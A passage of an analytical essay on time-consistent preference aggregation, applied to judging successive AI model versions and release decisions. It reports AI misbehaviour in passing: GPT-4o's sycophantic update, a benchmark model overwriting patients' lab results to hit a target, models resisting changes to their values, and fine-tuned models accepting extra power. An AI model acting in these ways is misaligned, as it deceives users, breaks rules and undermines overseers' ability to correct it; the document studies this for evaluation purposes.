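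Majority voting doesn't help. In another of their examples, three people with discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1 compare two changes with the status quo. Change A adds 1 unit today, removes 6 tomorrow and adds 6 the day after. Change B replaces those figures with 2, 6 and 3. The values are:

| Discount factor | Status quo | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
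| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Majorities prefer A to the status quo, B to A, and the status quo to B.

The theorem is about discounting, and the assistant's versions don't discount, so it does not rule out a consistent average of their preferences. If the company fixes an averaged weight of 0.5 on accuracy and applies it at every stage, it will never have a reason to reverse a plan.

### Letting the weights change

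Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties:

- Time invariance: preferences over what lies ahead are the same at every date, so that "10 now or 15 a day later" gets the same answer whenever the question comes up.
- Stationarity: at a single date, the ranking of two streams stays the same if both start one period later, with the same consumption put in front of each.

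Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency (in the sense used so far) imply the third. A joint preference that gives weight to people with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it must lack time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, but without that assumption the couple's joint preference can be time consistent.

Millner and Heal work out the weights this requires. If person i starts with weight w_i and has discount factor δ_i, then after τ periods the weight must be proportional to

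w_i δ_i^τ.

After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. The 10 is worth 5 + 8 = 13 and the 15 is worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, as they calculated the day before, so they wait as planned. Under the same formula, Constantine's share of the total weight falls from half to less than 1 per cent in ten days.

Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to keeping the weights constant and counting each person's utility over a whole lifetime, discounted to the starting date, so it is less harsh than it looks. They defend it with the example of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner divides the money equally. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her half, while Bertha has saved. A planner with time-invariant preferences would ignore what has already happened and give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find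 that unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her money.

Alcalá's *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2018) supports the reply with a model in which people pool their capital but consume separately. In this model, sharing output efficiently leads to changing weights of this form, with impatient people consuming more early on and patient people more later.

The defence is weaker for Constantine. He and Patience consume the same things, so he may get no early benefit to make up for his loss of influence. On the first day he cares very little about the tenth, so the falling weight matches his preferences at that point. But on the tenth day he will care about it fully, and the formula gives almost no weight to what he wants then.

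Millner and Heal accept that time invariance can describe some groups better. If successive generations of a country decide how much oil to extract, each will probably decide afresh by weighing the opinions of the people then alive. Successive versions of a policy may do the same if each averages everyone's objectives by its own formula. This is a prediction about what the versions will do, and it gives no reason to think the result is good.

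The distinction between stationary and time-consistent preferences affects how we should read the experiments. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports an experiment in which people chose payments on behalf of others with different assigned discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by the experimenters' definition. Millner and Heal object that the planners made each choice only once. To test time consistency, an experimenter would have to let the first period pass and ask the planners to choose again. The results show that the planners' preferences weren't stationary, as we would expect of anyone who takes into account people with different discount factors.

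### Keeping track of the past

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar result for artificial agents that serve several objectives. His example is an agent that either works or plays at each step. Play brings a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Work brings 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives:

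| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. At the next step the agent faces the same problem, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this cannot be avoided in general if rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ of the two objectives' values. Discounting each objective separately multiplies their future values by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are their discount factors. But dynamic consistency, which is time consistency for such an agent, requires one combined factor γ, so these multipliers must also equal w₁γ and w₂γ. If neither weight is zero,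 γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, as in Millner and Heal's formula. After it plays once, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again before working is then worth 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective, rather than everything it has done.

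This makes the agent consistent by holding every later step to the first step's preferences. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and thinks it a strong reason not to demand full consistency over long periods. Treating each step as a separate generation and adding up their utilities has a similar problem. If utilities are bounded, the weights must shrink quickly enough to keep the infinite total finite, and some finite group of early generations then decides everything. Looking only for the best unchanging policy is also unsatisfactory, because it would make the agent always work, even though playing once at the start would benefit the first step and harm no later step.

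His compromise, "historical discounting", mixes the weights inherited from the past with fresh ones. A parameter η sets the share of the inherited weights, so that η = 1 is full consistency and η = 0 ignores the past. Pitis tries it on a variant in which, over the first ten steps, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play instead of constant play:

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first step |
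|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first step gets about 97 per cent of the most it could get, and the later preferences eventually prevail. This works well because the first step discounts the distant future so heavily that it loses little by giving up control over it. Version 0 of the assistant, however, doesn't discount and gives stage 2 the same weight as its own stage, so any loss from giving up influence would count in full. Choosing η also means judging how long an old objective should keep its authority, which consistency alone can't determine.

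### An option that everyone now ranks lower

An average can also conflict with unanimity if present choices affect later preferences. In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) model a group whose planner chooses one option in each period. The state is the list of the members' current utility functions, and each choice affects the next state. They show that a few standard axioms, including a Pareto condition, require the planner's reward in each period to rank options by the sum of the members' current utilities. The planner then chooses the policy with the highest discounted total of rewards.

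The Pareto condition can apply to the reward function or to the policy in this model. If every member now prefers x to y, the condition on the reward function requires a higher immediate reward for x, and the condition on the policy requires that the planner not choose y. Kulkarni and Neth's policies satisfy the first condition but can violate the second.

Suppose there are two members, each of whom values x at 2 and y at 1. Choosing x leaves their preferences alone. Choosing y changes them, so that from the next period on each values y at 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

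- Always x: 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.
- Always y: 2 + 0.9 × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 92.

The planner chooses y, although both members currently prefer x. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, who studied this kind of model earlier, hold that an organisation should not choose an option when all its members prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth answer that this requirement may suit a series of votes but is not compelling when the aim is long-run welfare.

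Whether the policy or the condition is at fault depends on why y is worth more later. Suppose y is a training course that raises the members' later utilities by enabling them to do things they already value. If asked to compare the two complete futures, they would choose y themselves. The condition is at fault here because it is based only on the present period, and it would rule out a visit to the dentist for the same reason.

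But perhaps the members come to like y more and nothing else improves. By their present values, y will still be worth only 1 to each of them in every later period. Each therefore values a future of y at 10 and a future of x at 20, so both object to the whole plan and not just to its first step. The planner's total is still 92 because it counts the preferences that the plan will create. The rule that each stage values its own outcome did the same for Bob and the conspiracy theories. In this case the members' objection does count against the policy. A planner who chose y anyway would need a reason to think the new preferences are better than the old ones, and the higher total is not such a reason.

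A Pareto condition that compares complete futures by present preferences would permit the training course and rule out the second plan. But it gives no weight to the preferences of future members, which matters when they will exist whatever the group does now.

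## Applying the tests to updates of AI systems

Developers replace AI systems every few months and often change them in between. Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o, a language model used in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, had received five major updates, all under the same name. To apply the tests to such versions, an evaluator needs to know what each party prefers. In the assistant example, we stated each version's weights. A real language model contains no list of weights to look up, and its training may have rewarded something other than what its developer wrote down. The evaluator therefore has to choose whose standards to apply, then find out how well each version meets them. In this section, a judge is any party or document whose standard the evaluator uses.

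### Whose preferences could count

The most obvious standard for judging an update is the developer's own specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. One reason to use the current version is that the developer is responsible for the system, and another is that outsiders can check a published standard. There is also a reason to use an earlier version, since people came to depend on the system while that version was in force. If only the latest version counted, a developer could approve any change by rewriting the specification first. But the later version may correct a mistake in the earlier one, so it matters whether the developer had learned something or just wanted something different.

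Users have a claim because they live with the results. People who have not yet used a new version can judge it by standards it has not influenced, but they must rely on descriptions and short demonstrations. People who have used it for months know it better, but they may approve of it only because it changed them, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Users also disagree with one another. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 adults in the United States ten situations, each of which set two of five values against each other. Safety came first for 32.6 per cent of them, honesty for 22.6, autonomy (letting users decide for themselves) for 19.2, helpfulness for 18.1 and equity for 7.6. Averaged over everyone, four of the five values had almost the same weight, so the average hides nearly all of this disagreement. OpenAI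 acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default cannot suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. It is better to treat groups with different priorities as separate judges.

People disagree about whether the model's own stated preferences should count. One argument for counting them is that a model might have interests that replacing or retraining it could affect. Even someone who doubts this may want to record the preferences in case later research settles the question. The argument against is that training shapes what a model says about itself. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters whose change is in question. A developer could also train a model to approve of any successor, and counting that approval would count the developer's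 preferences twice.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. It also promised to preserve the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, for as long as the company exists. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found that promise still in Anthropic's documentation in October 2026, along with a commitment to give 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The notice period is not in the company's commercial terms. Preserving the weights allows Anthropic to run an old version beside a new one and compare them.

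Kaplan reviews recent experiments that suggest some models, in some settings, act to prevent changes to their values. This resistance is not evidence that the old objective was better, just as it is not for the ideal agents in the self-modification theorems.

### Measuring how versions differ

Comparing two specifications shows how the intended objective has changed. To find out how the system itself has changed, researchers give both versions the same questions or tasks.

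Mitic and colleagues gave their ten situations to 27 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek families. In one situation, a user with little saved and no other job lined up wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day. Writing the letter as requested counts as choosing autonomy, while going through the consequences first counts as choosing helpfulness. They tested each model on 21 wordings of every situation, with the two options in both orders, for 420 trials per model. An answer counted only if the model chose the same value in both orders. A value's weight in the model's profile is its share of the counted answers.

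From the oldest version to the newest, the weight on autonomy fell in five of the six families and rose in Grok. The weight on equity rose in five families and the weight on safety in four. Five out of six is weak evidence, and a test that used only the first and last versions gave a p-value of 0.375. The order of the versions in between provides stronger evidence. When Mitic and colleagues shuffled the versions within each family, trends as strong as the real ones appeared about 1.3 per cent of the time.

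Autonomy's share of the answers fell mainly in low-stakes situations such as the resignation letter, where it dropped by 22 percentage points on average. Nearly half of that drop comes from DeepSeek, whose models went from choosing autonomy in 18 of 27 counted answers to 1 of 35. In high-stakes situations the average hardly moved, largely because Gemini's fall from 35 per cent to zero offset Grok's rise from zero to 41 per cent. An average across developers can therefore hide a large change for people who use only one developer's models.

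These profiles come closer to an objective than the other measures in this section, because each answer shows which of two values the model chose. But their weights do not work like the assistant's 0.8 and 0.2. Each value appears in only four of the ten situations, so a model that always chose safety and answered every question consistently would give safety a weight of just 0.4. The highest safety weight that Mitic and colleagues found was 0.394, which suggests that safety won nearly every comparison in that model, not that it made up 39 per cent of what the model valued. The profiles also do not show how much of one value a model would give up for another, and a different situation might reverse any of the choices. An evaluator can use them to see which values a version favours, but not to calculate totals like those for Keep and Shift.

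*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models break rules to reach a target. In each of its 40 scenarios, a model carries out a task with computer tools. One version of each scenario orders the model to reach the target, and the other only gives it a strong incentive to do so. In one scenario, the model must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. A panel of AI models graded the severity of each run from 0 to 5, and a median grade of 3 or more counted as a violation.

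For nine model families, Li and colleagues compared a current version with its predecessor:

| Family | Violation rate, earlier version | Violation rate, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 35.4% | 28.8% |
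| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT, whose releases got worse on this test, are larger than sampling noise would plausibly explain. For the other seven, 40 scenarios are too few to tell whether the rate changed, although the average severity of the runs clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

The benchmark measures behaviour, so a higher violation rate could mean that the new version gives less weight to rules or that it is better at finding loopholes. When Li and colleagues asked the models to grade their own runs, most models rated most of their violations as unethical, and GPT-5.5 did so in 14 of 17 cases. What a model endorses when asked can thus differ from what it does under pressure, and an evaluator can't simply treat either as the model's objective. The scenarios are invented and no person checked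 the grades, so the rates are not estimates of how often these models break rules in ordinary use.

Whether versions are getting better also depends on which trait someone measures. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, had 18 models fill in blanks in short passages by choosing among options that ranged from less to more of a trait. Newer models from four developers were less sycophantic than their predecessors, meaning less inclined to please or defer to people at the expense of the truth. A family of models can become less flattering while becoming less willing to let users decide for themselves.

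### How much of a difference is noise

Language models answer differently each time, so two tests of an unchanged model will not give quite the same result. Kaplan's instrument first measures this variation by asking each model every question twice. Kaplan then creates drift of a known strength by fine-tuning (further training) two small open models on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of answers that are subtly harmful.

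His main tests use 30 questions per trait, each worded six ways, and can reliably detect shifts of about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the trait. Rare behaviour is much harder to track. A study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent.

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. Kaplan measured how often it declined offers of more resources or influence than its task required. The table shows how this rate changed, in percentage points, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice:

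| Share of harmful advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice looks unchanged with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it declines such offers 30 percentage points less often. Operators sometimes turn reasoning off to save money, so an evaluator should treat the settings as part of the version and test each combination that people will use.

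Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity, which shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice even when the answers did not. But training on correct advice alone moved the internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's behaviour on these questions any worse. The internal reading shows that something has changed, but it doesn't measure the objective either. Kaplan studied only two small models and induced their drift on purpose, so the effect of reasoning may differ in larger models and in ordinary updates.

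### When a new version begins

The boundary between one version and the next is not always clear. Facchini distinguishes a changed service ("version drift") from a replaced model ("product drift"). In the first case, the provider keeps the model but changes something around it, such as a safety filter, the default settings or the computers it runs on. Anthropic, for example, redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In the second case, the provider retires the model or sends requests for it to a different one. Google, for example, has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026.

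Facchini asked models to decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founder varied only in name and university. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more than other founders. A year later, the gap under the same model name was 0.37. Taken together, nine such effects had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change was significant on the strictest test. The answers alone could not show whether OpenAI had changed the service or substituted another model.

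Facchini also compared four retired or ageing models with their successors, and all four successors behaved differently. Three of these comparisons span a year, so the passage of time may explain part of the difference. The new DeepSeek model still favoured elite founders, but more in whom it funded and less in how much they received. Their lead in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while their lead in the amount received, among those funded, fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

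These results describe behaviour, and what they imply about the objective depends on the kind of change. A new filter can change what users see without changing the model's objective, but a replacement model may also have a different objective. An evaluator who cares about effects on users should start a new stage in both cases.

Outside evaluators may get little warning before a model is retired. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a retirement, although their stated policy was six. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only one was still available by the same route a year later. Evaluators who want to compare a future version with the present one should therefore store the present one's answers now.

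None of these measurements yields a full objective, so the practical way to run a dominance test is to have every judge rate both versions' answers to the same tasks. If a judge's bias is the same for both versions, it cancels in the comparison. Kaplan makes this argument for AI graders, but makes an exception for changes that fall entirely within the grader's blind spots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

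OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update gave a lot of weight to users' immediate reactions. OpenAI trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and in its statement of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. The test results before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that the problem might have come from combining several changes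 that had each looked beneficial alone.

VentureBeat (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives objected once the update was public. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He pointed out that the Model Spec has an entire section against sycophancy.

The release therefore followed the judgment of users rating a single answer or a short trial. Three days later, users' view of the model as a whole prevailed, and the specification supported it. Some people may have been on both sides, since a person can enjoy each compliment and still object to a system that praises everything. The drift was in what training rewarded, not in the developer's objective, since the specification's position on flattery had not changed. A dominance test with the specification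 among its judges would have blocked the release, but only if someone had measured sycophancy.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and decided to treat behaviour problems like other safety risks when testing models, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). A flattering answer is less likely to win long-term satisfaction than a quick thumbs-up. But people who rate a system after a year have had a year to adapt to it, so the system can influence long-term satisfaction more than it can influence a quick rating.

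The update was easier to reverse because it was short-lived. Few people had time to get used to it, and the earlier version was ready to restore. If it had lasted a year, some people who disliked the flattery would have left, and some who stayed might have objected to losing it.

### Training on preferences that an earlier version shaped

If a company trains each version on ratings from users of the previous one, those ratings may partly reflect the earlier version's influence. People get used to a version, the company collects their ratings, and the next version gives them more of what they rated highly. This can happen even if no system plans to influence its users.

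A calculation with invented numbers shows how small biases can add up. Let x be the weight that a version of the assistant gives to approval. Without the assistant, users would give approval a weight of 0.3. Once they are used to a version, their weight moves most of the way towards it, to 0.8x + 0.2 × 0.3. Suppose that quick ratings also overstate what users want by 0.05. The next version's weight is then

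x′ = 0.8x + 0.06 + 0.05.

Starting from 0.3, the weights of successive versions are 0.35, 0.39 and 0.42, and they approach 0.55. If users did not adapt, the same bias would raise the weight only to 0.35, so adaptation makes the total change five times as large. No version differs from its predecessor by more than 0.05, and each is within 0.05 of what users wanted when the company collected their ratings. Only a comparison with the first version, or with people who have never used the assistant, would show the full change of 0.25.

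Ratings can also change when nobody's preferences do. Suppose half of the users give approval a weight of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If half of the first group stop using the assistant, the average among the remaining users is 0.6. The people who left still want what they wanted before, so a company that listens only to current users has stopped counting their preferences without deciding to.

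Models can take the place of users in this loop. Kaplan notes that developers increasingly train models on their own filtered outputs. Developers also use models to grade other models' answers. Bosnjakovic cites research in which models favoured answers from their own family, and in which bias grew as work passed along a chain of models, even when the chain mixed different models.

The GPT-4o case shows only the first half of the loop, in which ratings shape a model. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for users to adapt to it and for their new preferences to shape its successor. To look for the second half, in which a model shapes its users' preferences, a company could keep a randomly chosen group on the earlier version for several months while other users get the update, then ask both groups to compare answers from both versions. If the groups disagree, exposure to the update has changed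 what people want, but the company would still have to decide which group's preferences to trust.

### A release decision, step by step

Suppose the company's assistant first scored (9,3) for accuracy and approval and now scores (9,6). The company is considering a candidate that scores (6,9). Its engineers could also deliver a more moderate revision that scores (8,8).

The company should name its judges before it sees any results, so that it cannot pick the ones that agree with it. It names four, each with a weight on accuracy and the rest on approval. The original specification gives accuracy 0.8 and the current one 0.5. Users of the present version give it 0.6, and people who have tried the candidate for three months give it 0.2. (To keep the example short, everyone within a group agrees.) The company records what the model says about its successor but does not count it as a judge. The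 judges' values are:

| Judge | First version (9,3) | Present version (9,6) | Candidate (6,9) | Revision (8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original specification | 7.8 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Current specification | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Users of the present version | 6.6 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Users who tried the candidate | 4.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Next, the company decides which histories to compare. The two groups of users have different histories, because one has spent three months with the candidate. In an ordinary satisfaction survey, each group would rate only the version it uses, and the candidate would win by 8.4 to 7.8. This is the path-wise comparison under induced drift, and the candidate wins it because the trial changed how its users judge. The survey would be sound if the trial had been too short to change anyone's preferences. If each group rates both versions, users of the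 present version prefer to keep it, by 7.8 to 7.2, and users of the candidate prefer the candidate, by 8.4 to 6.6. The company can let the people in the trial keep the candidate because they prefer it, but their preference isn't a reason to move everyone else to it.

Neither the candidate nor the present version dominates the other. The revision comes closer to dominating the present version because three judges prefer it, but it is 0.4 worse by the original specification.

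With real measurements, the company must also decide in advance how large a difference it will ignore. If it ran 20 independent checks on an unchanged version, each a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant decline. Requiring no significant decline on any check would therefore block many harmless updates. It would also be a mistake to treat the absence of a significant decline as a tie when the test could have missed a large one. Kaplan's remedy is to report how large a change the test could have missed.

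The company then compares each option with every earlier version, which also helps catch cycles of approved changes. By the original specification, the candidate scores 6.6 and the first version 7.8, so releasing the candidate would more than undo the improvement since the start. The revision beats the first version by every judge's standard.

To check for lock-in, the company considers whether a release would be hard to reverse or would change the judges who later review it. If the company moved everyone to the candidate, users' weight on accuracy might fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Today's users would gain 0.6 by returning to the present version, but users with the new weight would lose 1.8. In a review a year later, almost no users would favour going back, even if today's users had been right. To guard against this, the company can keep a random group on the present version, store that version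 and its answers, retain the original specification as a judge, and set a date for the review. The revision needs its own trial because the company does not yet know how using it would change people.

Since no option dominates all the others, the company has to weigh the judges. It should publish its weights so that anyone who would count the judges differently can check whether that would change the decision. If the company assumes that a point means the same to every judge, it can average their weights on accuracy into a single number, w. The revision scores 8 whatever w is. The present version scores 6 + 3w, so it wins only if w is above 2/3, and the candidate scores 9 − 3w, so it wins only if w is below 1/3. Counting the four judges equally gives w = 0.525, and leaving out the people who tried the candidate gives 0.633, so the revision wins in both cases. But if the company leaves those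 people out and counts the original specification twice, w rises to 0.675 and the present version wins by 0.025.
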